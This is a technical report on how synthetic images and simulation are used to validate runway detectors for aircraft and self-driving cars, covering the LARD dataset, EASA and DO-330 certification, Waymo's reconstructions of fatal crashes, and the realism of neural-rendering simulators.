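| Trained to find | Score when only in-ODD runways count | Score when both kinds count | Extended runways found |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-ODD runways | 0.70 | 0.65 | 4,632 of 8,178 (57%) |
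| Both kinds | 0.63 | 0.69 | 7,808 of 8,178 (95%) |

Each detector does best on the task it was trained for, so the ranking depends on what the developer wants near the boundary. A system that warns a pilot who has drifted to one side should probably still detect the runway at 3.2°, but a system that must never report the neighbouring runway should not detect a runway at that angle.

The team proposes an extended score to reduce this dependence. It uses whichever set of extended runways gives the detector its best result, so it can never be lower than the ordinary score. Yet for the first detector, the team reports an extended score of 0.688 and an ordinary score of 0.697. The program evidently does not calculate exactly what the formula defines.

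The choice of overlap threshold matters more for safety. A predicted box matches the true box if the area they share, divided by the total area they cover, exceeds the threshold. The first detector scores 0.97 on in-ODD runways at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.81 at 0.75. A box that covers only the lower half of the true box just reaches an overlap of 0.5, but it cuts off the runway's two far corners, which the next stage needs.

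### Training on one generator and testing on another

Bougacha and colleagues then trained eleven copies of a newer detector, YOLOv11, with the same settings. They trained five copies on images from one generator each, five on images from all generators except one, and the last on images from all five. They tested every copy on images from each generator.

The copy of the model trained on all the data had the best average score. Leaving out one generator never improved that average, although the copy trained without Google Earth did better on Flight Simulator images. Among the copies trained on a single source, the Google Earth copy did best. The X-Plane copy did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had adapted to that simulator's runway models and textures. The ArcGIS and Bing Maps copies worked fairly well on each other's images, since both sources lay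 flat satellite pictures over the terrain.

The X-Plane result shows the risk of training and testing in one simulator. The copy trained on X-Plane would have scored well on X-Plane images, and only images from other sources exposed the problem. The advantage of using all five sources is harder to interpret. The copy trained on all five had about five times as many training images as a single-source copy, so some of the gain may come from quantity. It had also seen examples from every generator in the test.

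The copies trained on four generators and tested on the fifth give better evidence about unfamiliar images. They performed closer to the full copy than the single-source copies did, which suggests that varied training data helps with a new renderer. Variety also makes success on real images more plausible, but these tests do not measure it, because real approaches add camera effects, haze and reflections that none of the five sources had to reproduce.

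### The few tests on real footage

Pagetti and colleagues ran a detector trained on LARD images from all five generators on a real cockpit video of a landing at Lanzarote, an airport outside the data set, but they presented this as a demonstration and gave no score. Bougacha and colleagues also cite YOLO-RWY, a detector designed for runways, which brought significant gains on LARD's synthetic images and on both its ordinary and its difficult real ones. Such gains help in choosing between detectors, but they do not show that a detector's score on synthetic images predicts its score on real ones.

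The real set is also small. If a detector found the runway in 90 per cent of 103 independent frames, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. Even if it found the runway in every frame, its true miss rate could still be up to about 3 per cent. The frames show only 38 runways, and the team divides them into ordinary cases, difficult cases and a group for studying transfer from synthetic images, so estimates for each group are even less certain.

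A developer with a test aircraft could do much better by recording the camera image and the aircraft's position and tilt at the same moment, then rendering the same view in each generator. Version 2 already accepts lists of positions from outside sources. Running one detector on both the real and rendered images would be a paired open-loop test, and the developer could use the pairs to correct the error rate measured on synthetic images. Visiting more airports would matter more than recording more frames.

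### Turning an ODD into data requirements

Cappi and colleagues used the first LARD data set to work out how a developer could prove that its images match the ODD. They start with the conditions for the whole landing system, such as the approach cone, and translate them into properties of images, because the network takes images as input. The descent angle and distance determine where the runway appears in the image, how large it is and how stretched it looks. The developer must also translate weather into something like a range of contrast and brightness, and justify that translation.

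Experts also list what a person would use to recognise a runway. The four-sided shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector must still work without them. The colour of the surrounding fields should make no difference. Cars and a central barrier suggest a motorway. Engineers can use such a list to check whether the network relies on the wrong features. If an analysis shows that it relies on the colour of the grass, they need to change its training data.

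The result is a set of data quality requirements, four of which the team applied to LARD:

| Requirement | What the team checked | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable source: the images are good substitutes for what the aircraft's camera records | Left as "future work" | The whole reality gap |
| Completeness: the images cover the ODD | Plots of aircraft positions and a map of airports | How many gaps are acceptable |
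| Representativeness: each property has the right range and distribution | Runway position, shape and size in the training and test images | Whether either set matches real landings |
| Accuracy: the labels are correct | Labels calculated by projection | Errors in the corner coordinates |

Three of the four checks can succeed even if the images look nothing like reality. The representativeness check assumes that the test set represents the ODD and compares the training set with it. Because the same generator made nearly all the images in both sets, a flaw in the generator would appear in both and leave the comparison unchanged. Cappi and colleagues also plotted the 103 real frames, in which the runway appeared slightly further towards the lower right, probably because the cameras were inside the cockpit.

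Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, later compared 12,212 of LARD's training images with the approach cone and found only 7,868 (64 per cent) inside it. The plots had shown that the images span the cone, but not how many fell outside it.

This may be because Ducoffe and colleagues sampled positions by adding random noise from a bell-shaped distribution to the middle of each range, which sometimes gives values outside the range. If the six quantities vary independently and each stays inside its range 93 per cent of the time, all six do so in about 65 per cent of images (0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65). Dario and colleagues removed the images with out-of-range values before training their own detector, which left 27 runways for training and tuning.

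A developer can also use counts to test completeness, for example by dividing each of the six quantities into intervals and counting the images in every combination. Three intervals per quantity give 729 combinations, with about 11 images in each if the 7,868 images were spread evenly. Five intervals give 15,625 combinations, so about half would be empty even if no two images shared one. The developer has to set the number of intervals in advance, because otherwise it could choose a number that the data happen to pass.

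### What EASA wants from synthetic data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) explored these questions with Daedalean before it wrote guidance, in a 2020 joint study of how to assure the design of neural networks. A second Daedalean study, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2021, examined the design of a runway landing system in detail. Bougacha and colleagues list this work among the projects that researchers validated in realistic flight or simulator campaigns. Both studies are research reports and do not give developers permission to use a runway detector.

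The studies developed what EASA calls the W-shaped process. In ordinary development, engineers write requirements, build the system and test it against the requirements, a sequence drawn as a V. A learned component needs a second V inside the first, in which developers specify and collect the data, train the network and test it, then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and test it again.

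In its 2024 concept paper, EASA allows developers to use synthetic data to fill gaps in a data set. It is stricter about the final test set, which should ideally consist of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the aircraft's normal flight limits. The developer of a runway detector could therefore test mostly on real approaches and use synthetic images for steep or badly aligned ones that would be dangerous to fly. LARD's second version, whose test images are all synthetic, would not meet this ideal by itself.

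EASA makes one exception for surrogate models, networks that imitate an existing high-fidelity calculation. Developers may test these entirely on data from that calculation, because its output is what the network is meant to reproduce. A runway detector has no such reference, because its output must match the real runway.

EASA also warns about errors that arise when developers use a different camera from the one on the aircraft or take all their data from one source. Both warnings apply to images from a single simulator. EASA considers simple measurements such as brightness too shallow on their own for judging whether images are representative. The 2020 study with Daedalean describes an alternative, a program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended conditions. The program must give high values to data from those conditions and low values to other data. A developer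 could build one from real approach images and apply it to synthetic ones. A low value would be a reason to reject the generator, but a high value would not prove that a detector makes the same errors on real and synthetic images.

A follow-up project, MLEAP, looked for practical methods. In *MLEAP*, the 2024 summary by the project's contractors, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report that no single tool can show that a data set is complete and representative. Every method needed careful expert analysis. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect the answer, and none of the methods could isolate even a few of them.

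MLEAP also tested generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Even a precise bound would not cover the reality gap, because the standard theory assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data. MLEAP did not try the methods on landing, as its three examples were air traffic speech, drone collision avoidance and aircraft inspection.

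### Rules in draft and credit not yet given

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to the rules for particular areas of aviation. Until that step is complete, the specifications do not directly apply to the approval of an aircraft system.

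In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers would have to define the operating domain, show that their training and test data represent it, keep the data sets independent and trace where the data came from. Systems would not be allowed to keep learning in service. EASA gives no separate rule for synthetic data there, so a developer using such data would presumably have to show, as with any other data, that they represent real operating conditions. EASA (2026) also consulted until 12 August on a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to advanced automation with a remote human or no human present.

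Industry is writing a matching standard, which SAE International calls ARP6983 and the European body EUROCAE calls ED-324. In 2024 Cappi and colleagues expected it soon, but it was still forthcoming when Pagetti and colleagues spoke in 2025. It would require developers to trace the ODD to the data and the data back to the ODD. Tracing the data back to the ODD would catch images like the 36 per cent that Dario and colleagues removed. Once published, the standard could settle what counts as evidence only if an authority accepted it as a way of meeting its rules.

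No aviation authority is publicly known to have given certification credit for synthetic images used to test a runway detector. Authorities accept simulation for conventional automatic landing, where developers simulate many landings in varied winds and check the simulator against flight tests. The physics of an aircraft in wind is well understood, and engineers can compare measured touchdown points with predicted ones. There is not yet any agreement on which measurements would validate a simulator used to test a camera and a neural network.

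### Qualifying an image generator under DO-330

Aviation already has a procedure for trusting software that helps to build or check other software. It is DO-330, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. A developer has to qualify a tool if the tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. The effort depends on the harm an error could do, from level 1, the most demanding, to level 5. For the most critical aircraft software, the levels are:

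| Use of the tool | Possible harm | Level | Possible example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its output becomes part of the aircraft's software | It adds an error | 1 | A program that converts the trained network into code for the aircraft |
| It automates a check, and the developer uses the result to drop other work | It misses an error | 4 | An image generator whose tests replace some flight tests |
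| It only automates a check | It misses an error | 5 | A program that counts undetected runways |

The examples are a plausible reading of DO-330, since it predates this use of synthetic images. To qualify a tool, the developer specifies what it must do and shows that it does so in the setting where engineers will use it. For LARD's labelling software, the requirement might be that every projected corner lies within one pixel of its true position in the rendered image. Engineers could test that without real photographs.

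Such a qualification would verify the software but would not show that its images are realistic. A generator can place every corner correctly and still draw the runway too sharp, too clean or too bright. The developer could add a requirement that detectors make similar errors on rendered and real runways, but showing that the tool meets it would take real images of the same views.

Commercial generators are also difficult to qualify. Ducoffe and colleagues point out that Google does not disclose how Earth Studio combines and alters satellite pictures, and a provider can change its imagery at any time. A developer can avoid part of this problem by storing a fixed test set and checking its images instead of qualifying the generator. Two people, each taking a minute per image, could check the labels of 2,200 images in less than a week. They would find it harder to judge whether those images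 are as difficult for a neural network as the real view.

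## Waymo's re-creation of fatal crashes

Engineers can use police reports, photographs and witness statements to rebuild a serious road crash in a simulator, then replace one of the drivers. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for fatal crashes in Chandler, a city near Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo already ran driverless taxis. The replacement driver was Waymo's own software, and all the researchers worked at Waymo.

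Waymo re-creates fatal crashes in simulation because severe crashes are rare. Its cars drove 6.1 million miles on public roads in 2019 without a high-severity collision, so those miles provided no evidence of how the software behaves in one. Re-creating ten years of a city's fatal crashes lets Waymo test the software in dozens of them.

### From police report to simulation

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The team obtained usable records for 92 and dropped one because the road had since changed. It kept only passenger vehicles without trailers, on Waymo-mapped roads with speed limits of 45 mph (72 km/h) or less. This left 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles whose drivers the software could replace.

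An outside engineering firm worked out how each vehicle moved before the impact. Its experts did not know what the reconstructions were for or that Waymo would use them, so they had no reason to favour the software.

The researchers classified each party as an initiator or a responder. The initiator made the first unexpected move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder had to react to it. These roles do not imply legal blame. Of the 91 vehicles, 52 were initiators and 39 were responders. The software replaced one driver at a time.

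If a driver doing 60 mph in a 40 mph zone hit a car that had run a stop sign, Waymo's software, put in that driver's place, would keep to 40 mph and reach the junction after the other car had gone. The simulation would record an avoided crash without having tested how the software responds to the other car. The team therefore calculated where the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted, and timed the software's approach so that it would arrive there at the same moment as the other vehicle. The software started far enough back to be driving normally before the other vehicle came within range of its sensors.

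### Crashes avoided in each role

| Role the software took | Simulations | Avoided | Milder | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

The perfect score for initiators is the less informative result. The original drivers had drifted off the road, run red lights or turned without enough of a gap, and Waymo designed its software to avoid these mistakes.

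As a responder, the software had to deal with somebody else's mistake. In 20 of the 32 crashes it avoided, it detected the danger early enough not to need an emergency manoeuvre, which the study defined as braking harder than half the acceleration of gravity or turning sharply. In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the car from behind, once while the car was waiting at a red light.

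The four milder crashes had a lower estimated risk of serious injury than the originals. In each, a vehicle turned left across the software's path too late for it to stop. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in the best case, but only from 43 to 35 mph in the worst, a crash with a motorcyclist in which that risk fell from 48 to 37 per cent.

The sample is small. If the 39 responder cases were drawn at random from such conflicts, the true share the software avoids could be anywhere from about 67 to 91 per cent.

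### An attentive driver as the yardstick

Police reported that many of the drivers in these crashes were impaired, and others may have been tired or looking at a phone. Outperforming them is a low standard for software that doesn't get drunk or distracted. The follow-up, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (written by Scanlon and colleagues in 2022 and published by SAE International in April 2026), therefore compares the software with a stricter standard, a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"). Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) describes NIEON as a consistent, always attentive driver who does not exist in the human population.

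The model takes over when a conflict begins. Its reaction time, based on recordings of real drivers who were watching the road, depends on how quickly evidence of danger builds up. It then brakes, reaching a maximum deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in about 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve.

The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which the software needed an emergency manoeuvre:

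| Driver | Crashes avoided | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 (75%) | 93% |
| Attentive-driver model | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 84% |

Waymo's software and its model of an attentive driver both avoided every crash with a pedestrian or cyclist and every head-on crash. Their results differed only at junctions, where the software reacted earlier. The model crashed six times, and in three of those crashes it had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. The software avoided two more crashes than the model, but a model that reacted slightly faster might also have avoided those two. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) reports that the estimated chance of a skilled, attentive driver preventing a collision depends strongly on the driver model chosen. Waymo's model uses a single reaction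 time for each scenario, although attentive people's reaction times vary.

A second limitation is that the model starts each conflict at the software's speed and position. This isolates the emergency reaction, as intended, but leaves out anything a careful driver might have done earlier. In one case the model did worse than the driver in the original crash, who had been travelling just below the speed limit, because the model started at the software's higher speed.

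In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in Waymo's model an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If Waymo applied the model as it did in the Chandler study, the calculation compares only how the car and the modeled driver brake from 17 mph, not whether a careful driver would have passed a school and a double-parked car at that speed.

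### What the simulation left out

The simulator modelled the sensors' range, field of view and delays, and how the system gains confidence about what an object is. It modelled only average performance, so an unusually late detection could not occur. Waymo checked this model against recorded sensor data, but the study gives no figures for how closely they matched.

Braking half a second earlier can decide whether a car hits a pedestrian. A car travelling at 40 mph that brakes at 8.3 metres per second squared needs 19 metres to stop once the brakes act. If a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the brakes act after half a second, the car stops about 2 metres short. If they act after a full second, it hits the pedestrian at about 24 mph.

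The simulated streets were also emptier than real ones, because police records rarely describe vehicles that were not involved. A van waiting to turn could have hidden the oncoming car from the software's sensors, or blocked the lane into which the software swerved. The missing traffic casts the most doubt on the 20 crashes that the software avoided by reacting early, because those early reactions depended on a clear view.

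The other party never reacted to the software. This usually makes the test harder, because real drivers often brake before an impact. But it also makes the other vehicle easier to predict than a real one, whose driver might swerve in the same direction as the software.

The team ran every simulation five times and reported the worst result. Whether a case ended in a crash was the same in all five runs. But the runs all used the same reconstruction, so they could not reveal an error in it, such as a wrong estimate of the other car's speed. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that in some junction cases, small changes could turn an avoided crash into a collision or the reverse.

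They offer two replies to these doubts. The software avoided most crashes without an emergency manoeuvre, so it could often have braked harder if it had detected a hazard late. They also assume that its performance varies less than a human's, since it cannot be drunk or drowsy. The first reply is reasonable for modest delays, but not for a pedestrian the software never detects. The simulation could not test the second, because it held sensor performance at its average.

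### Failures that human crashes do not contain

A sample of human crashes can show whether software repeats human mistakes, but not whether it makes new ones. Waymo's recalls give examples:

- **School buses.** Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after cars passed stopped school buses. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked, because most of the violations came after it. Waymo replies that it has had no citations since March 2026.
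- **Flooded roads.** In April 2026 an unoccupied car drove into a flooded stretch of road. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that the software could slow down for standing water without stopping.
- **Closed lanes and police signals.** Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. California had barred its cars from freeways after several of them entered construction zones.

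The Chandler simulations could hardly have revealed these faults. They excluded freeways, and the road was dry in every crash for which police recorded the surface. They also re-created only fatal crashes, which leaves out cases where a car passes a school bus without hitting anyone.

Scanlon and colleagues make the same general point, and write that the study is not sufficient to demonstrate readiness. They say Waymo looks for the software's own failures by other means, including hazard analysis, billions of miles of simulated driving and a gradual introduction with trained operators. The recalls show that those methods also missed some failures.

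### The simulated results beside the road record

Waymo's crash figures up to June 2026 offer a partial check on the simulation. The software avoided 84 of the 91 simulated crashes, or 92 per cent. On the road, Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had, or about three crashes instead of 58. With so few crashes, chance alone leaves a range of roughly 85 to 99 per cent for the road figure. The two percentages are roughly comparable because both count vehicles in crashes.

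The pattern by type of crash is more revealing than the total:

| Type of crash | Avoided in the Chandler simulations | Real crashes with any injury, compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Junction | 53 of 57 (93%) | 96% fewer (15 instead of 404) |
| Pedestrian | 16 of 16 | 93% fewer (7 instead of 93) |
| Cyclist | 4 of 4 | 86% fewer (9 instead of 65) |
| Single vehicle | 6 of 6 | 97% fewer (2 instead of 72) |
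| Front to rear | 2 of 5 (40%) | 48% fewer (88 instead of 169) |

The simulations suggested that the software would help least when another vehicle hits the car from behind, and on the road, front-to-rear crashes did fall least. The simulations matched the road results less well for head-on crashes. The software avoided all three head-on crashes in simulation, but on the road Waymo counts nine in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

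This broad agreement makes it unlikely that the simulator greatly exaggerated the software's ability to avoid crashes. If it had done so for pedestrians, for example, Waymo's cars would probably have injured far more than seven of them. But the simulations covered fatal crashes in one city with the software of February 2021, while the road figures cover injuries of every severity in five metropolitan areas, over many software releases.

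Matching percentages also don't show that the simulator was right about any particular crash, because false passes and false alarms can cancel out. To check that, Waymo would need paired tests that compare simulated and real outcomes for the same conflict. It could stage some of the reconstructed conflicts on a track with a real car, or rebuild its own recorded collisions in the simulator and see whether the simulated car also crashes.

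The road figures are not yet enough to confirm a reduction in deaths, because at the national rate human drivers would have been involved in only about three fatalities over the same distance. Waymo answers questions about fatalities partly by citing the Chandler study, so it is still using simulation in place of the road evidence that might confirm the simulated results.

The figures are no test of the claim about attentive drivers either, because their benchmark is the average human driver. Waymo explains that nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

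### Simulation in Waymo's safety case

The Chandler study demonstrates a method that Waymo uses on a larger scale. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. In its safety case, Waymo argues that these criteria are reasonable and that it applies them credibly. Simulation contributes to several of the criteria, and two depend on it heavily.

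The first is collision avoidance testing, in which the software faces conflicts that other road users start. Engineers grade it as better than, equal to or worse than a reference such as the attentive-driver model, and each group of scenarios has its own pass mark. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix.

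It also shows a consequence of letting the reference model inherit the software's driving. One new release braked earlier than its predecessor and had more simulated collisions. The change also altered when the reference model began to react, and the release still met the criteria, so Waymo did no further testing. Such a change would be easier to judge against a reference that stayed the same across releases.

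The second criterion is a predicted collision rate per million miles, which Waymo compares with a human rate for each level of severity. The prediction combines real collisions with simulated ones. When a test driver takes control, engineers simulate what the software would have done if the driver had not, and check whether the car would have hit anything. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that these simulations start from the car's recorded sensor data, so they include what the sensors picked up before the driver stepped in, which the Chandler simulations could not. Of the 47 contacts that Waymo counted for 2019, 29 were simulated.

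A committee of senior staff weighs the twelve criteria without a formula, and a safety board makes the decision. The board can limit the remaining risk by introducing the software in stages or capping the fleet's mileage. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) had already rejected basing the decision on simulation alone or driving alone. According to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026), the software drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, and Waymo now also generates scenes with a neural network, the Waymo World Model.

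The German testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's safety case in 2025. EVMagz reports that the audit examined how Waymo develops and maintains the case, including its policies and their implementation. The audit is useful evidence about the company's procedures, but it does not establish that the simulator's predictions are accurate.

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. They say crash data collected after a release should confirm the estimates made before it. Waymo's crash reports are already public, so outsiders could make that comparison themselves if the company published the predicted collision rate for each release in advance.

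## Test scenes made by neural networks

Scenes rebuilt from police reports lack most of the surrounding street. Neural networks can supply the missing detail in two ways. Neural reconstruction turns recordings of a real drive into a scene that a virtual camera can view from new positions. A generative world model predicts what the car's sensors would pick up next, given a description of the scene and the car's steering and braking.

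### Rebuilding a recorded drive

Gaussian splatting, a widely used method, represents a street as a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, size, colour and opacity. To draw a pixel, software sorts the blobs along the line of sight, nearest first, and adds up their colours:

pixel = Σ cᵢ × αᵢ × (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁).

Here c is a blob's colour and α its opacity, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (solid). The brackets give the share of light that the nearer blobs let through. A program compares the drawn images with the recorded ones and adjusts the blobs until the images match. A neural radiance field (NeRF) uses a similar sum, but a neural network supplies the colour and density at each point along the line.

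This process makes the images agree at the recorded camera positions but does not ensure that they are right elsewhere. A car mostly moves forwards, so its camera records an object straight ahead from almost the same direction in every frame. Suppose the program places a stopped car at 22 metres instead of 20 and makes it 10 per cent larger. The picture from the recorded position is the same. If the simulated vehicle moves one 3.5-metre lane across, a camera with 1,920 pixels over 60 degrees shows the stopped car about 26 pixels from its true place, a sixth of the car's width. Lidar readings reduce such errors because they measure distance, but they do not cover surfaces that no sensor detected.

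*Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (2024) compared several detectors on real images and on NeRF copies of them. It also examined views far from the recorded drive, but no real images existed for those views, so nobody could directly measure the gap between real and rendered results there. At the time, no neural rendering method for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray. A detector could therefore pass a test on a rendered rainy street and fail in the spray behind a real lorry.

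The researchers also tried altering the training data to make the detectors less sensitive to rendering faults, and checked that this did not harm performance on real images. This can narrow the gap without making the scenes more realistic. A developer who uses the method has to put the retrained detector in the car, because its test results do not apply to the original detector.

### Generating a scene from a description

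A world model learns from video by predicting the next frames from the previous ones. Developers then add ways to control it. *GAIA-2* (2025), from the British company Wayve, accepts structured descriptions of a scene and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network produces to summarise its input.

Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's actions and the layout of roads and road users, and they can set conditions such as weather by describing them in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

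Waymo argues that its model stays realistic on routes where splatting breaks down for lack of recorded views. A world model can do this because it fills missing areas with something plausible. If the cameras saw a parked van from only one side, splatting may leave a hole or a smear behind it, which an engineer can notice. A world model draws ordinary pavement there, even if a child was standing on it.

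The gap should be smallest for scenes that resemble many training examples, such as a busy street at noon. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model has to infer the elephant's lidar points from video and from other objects, and engineers would need a real lidar recording of an elephant to check them.

Emergency braking is more common, but the training data still contains few examples because drivers seldom brake as hard as they can. If a world model also predicts the car's motion, it might show a stop from 50 km/h in 12 metres when the real car needs 14. The simulation would then miss a collision with a pedestrian 13 metres away. Developers can avoid this error by calculating the car's motion with a conventional vehicle model and using the network only to generate the sensor data.

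### Objects that vanish or appear

The effect of a missing object depends on how the simulator tracks the scene. In *Simulator realism*, Urtasun (2025) distinguishes controllable simulators, which model road users, sensors and vehicle motion explicitly, from black-box neural simulators, which generate sensor data directly. Urtasun heads Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving lorries.

A controllable simulator has a list of where everybody is. If the images leave out a pedestrian on the list, the car drives on and the program records a collision, which is a false alarm if the real detector would have seen the person. A black-box simulator may have no such list. Then, if a pedestrian disappears from the generated images two seconds before the car arrives, the car drives through the empty space, the program records no collision, and the test counts as a pass.

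Splatting can also make an object fainter without removing it. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat appeared in only a few recorded frames, and the blobs that represent the coat ended up with an opacity of 0.3. If the coat's brightness is 20 and that of the road behind it is 120, the pixel's brightness is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 120 = 90, which differs from the road's by 30 instead of 100.

Invented objects usually cause false alarms, since the car brakes for something that is not there. They can also cause false passes, for example when a smear that looks like a person makes the car slow down early and the lower speed keeps it from hitting a real hazard further on.

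Errors can build up in a world model because each new frame depends on earlier generated frames. If the chance of losing an object were 0.5 per cent per second, it would be about 5 per cent over ten seconds and 26 per cent over a minute. Some manoeuvres, such as negotiating a narrow lane, need longer simulations. Waymo acknowledges that stable quality is harder to maintain in these, and has built a more efficient version of its model for them.

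### The companies' own figures

Waabi reports the highest figure, a realism score of 99.7 per cent for its simulator, Waabi World. Urtasun describes a paired closed-loop test. Engineers rebuild a real drive as a digital twin, matching the road users, weather and light. The same release of the driving software then drives in the simulator for some tens of seconds, and the engineers compare its path with the real lorry's:

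realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

This design is much stronger than comparing images, because it tests whether the vehicle does the same thing in the same situation. Urtasun also rejects comparisons of overall rates, since a lorry might brake hard equally often in both settings but for different reasons.

The 99.7 per cent score is harder to interpret because Urtasun does not say what the distance is relative to or give the number of pairs. If the distance is relative to the length of the drive, then for a lorry that travels 556 metres in 20 seconds at 100 km/h, a 0.3 per cent difference is 1.7 metres. A difference of that size hardly matters on an open road, but it can determine whether a lorry stops in time. An average can also hide a serious mismatch, since 99 perfect pairs and one that scores 70 per cent average 99.7 per cent.

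Urtasun's five published examples are ordinary motorway manoeuvres, mostly lane changes and merges, with scores from 99.0 to 99.8. None is an emergency stop. TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results* reports that Waabi considers the simulation accurate enough to prove its lorries safe without running them for miles on real roads. The published evidence supports only the narrower claim that the simulator reproduces the lorry's path in routine motorway driving.

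Parallel Domain, which sells simulated sensor data, tested only detection. Parallel Domain's *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) reports that pedestrian detectors perform within 10 per cent of their real results on its digital twins of real places. The company ran three general-purpose detectors on 245 real frames from 26 residential scenes in Waymo's public data set, and on simulated frames from eight other locations. For each detector, it averaged the differences in three scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1:

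| Detector | Average precision | Area under the precision-recall curve | F1 score | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.098 | 0.121 | 0.081 | 0.100 |
| GLIP | 0.014 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.069 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.034 | 0.021 |

The 10 per cent figure is the result for the worst detector. Parallel Domain's summary gives the difference in average precision as 1 to 3 per cent, which contradicts the company's own figure of 9.8 per cent for DINO. The company also admits that the real and simulated scenes were not paired, so differences between the streets could have widened the gap or hidden part of it.

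In each simulated frame, the nearest pedestrian stood 15 to 30 metres away and there was no other traffic, so the test left out the distant and half-hidden people whom detectors tend to miss. The detectors also tended to find a larger share of the pedestrians in simulation, and the company thinks small flaws in the images prompted extra detections. This is dangerous because an unsafe detector could pass the test. If a gap of 10 points applied to the detection rate, a detector that found 95 per cent of simulated pedestrians might find 85 per cent of real ones and miss three times as many.

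Wayve's claims for GAIA-3, its 2025 world model, are more general. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reports that early studies found that simulated tests closely matched real driving and that the rejection rate for synthetic tests fell fivefold. EVMagz describes the early tests as internal. A lower rejection rate saves time, but it does not measure agreement with reality and could result from more lenient checks. Wayve is working with Warwick Manufacturing Group, and EVMagz reports that DriveSafeSim, a publicly funded British project, will examine whether such world models can be used in formal safety evaluation.

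Waymo's announcement of its world model gave no realism figure and, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. No outside group appears to have published a replication of any of these four companies' tests.

### An outside test with a full-size car

University research offers some independent evidence about the techniques, though not about the companies' products. For a 2026 master's thesis from Turin, *Sim-to-Real Autonomous Driving Testing via Scene Reconstruction and Neural Rendering*, Jannussi had a neural network steer a Volkswagen Passat along a public street with parked cars while a human controlled the speed. Jannussi then rebuilt the street in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and let the same network steer using images from four sources. One was the image generator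 Stable Diffusion, which turned outlines of the simulated scene into pictures. The table gives the average share of the route that the car completed in three runs.

| Source of the images | Sun | Cloud | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real street | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Gaussian splatting | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| NeRF | 71% | 100% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion | 38% | 71% | 16% |
| CARLA without neural rendering | 30% | 21% | 25% |

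Splatting matched the real pass-or-fail result in all three conditions, while ordinary simulation gave false alarms in sun and cloud. In snow, every run failed in every setting, but the car got further with splatting than on the road. Two of the three real runs ended a little over a third of the way along the route. With splatting, the car drove past those places in all three runs and reached about 70 per cent of the route, so an engineer using the simulation to find where the car fails in snow would have missed two of the three places.

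All the real failures in snow happened because the car turned too little. Slippery asphalt is a possible cause, and better images would not correct for it, because they don't change the simulated tyres. In one run, the simulated car drove past the point of the furthest real failure and stopped only because the splatting software had no recorded views from there. A scene rebuilt from recordings therefore can't show how the car would drive along a stretch that no camera covered.

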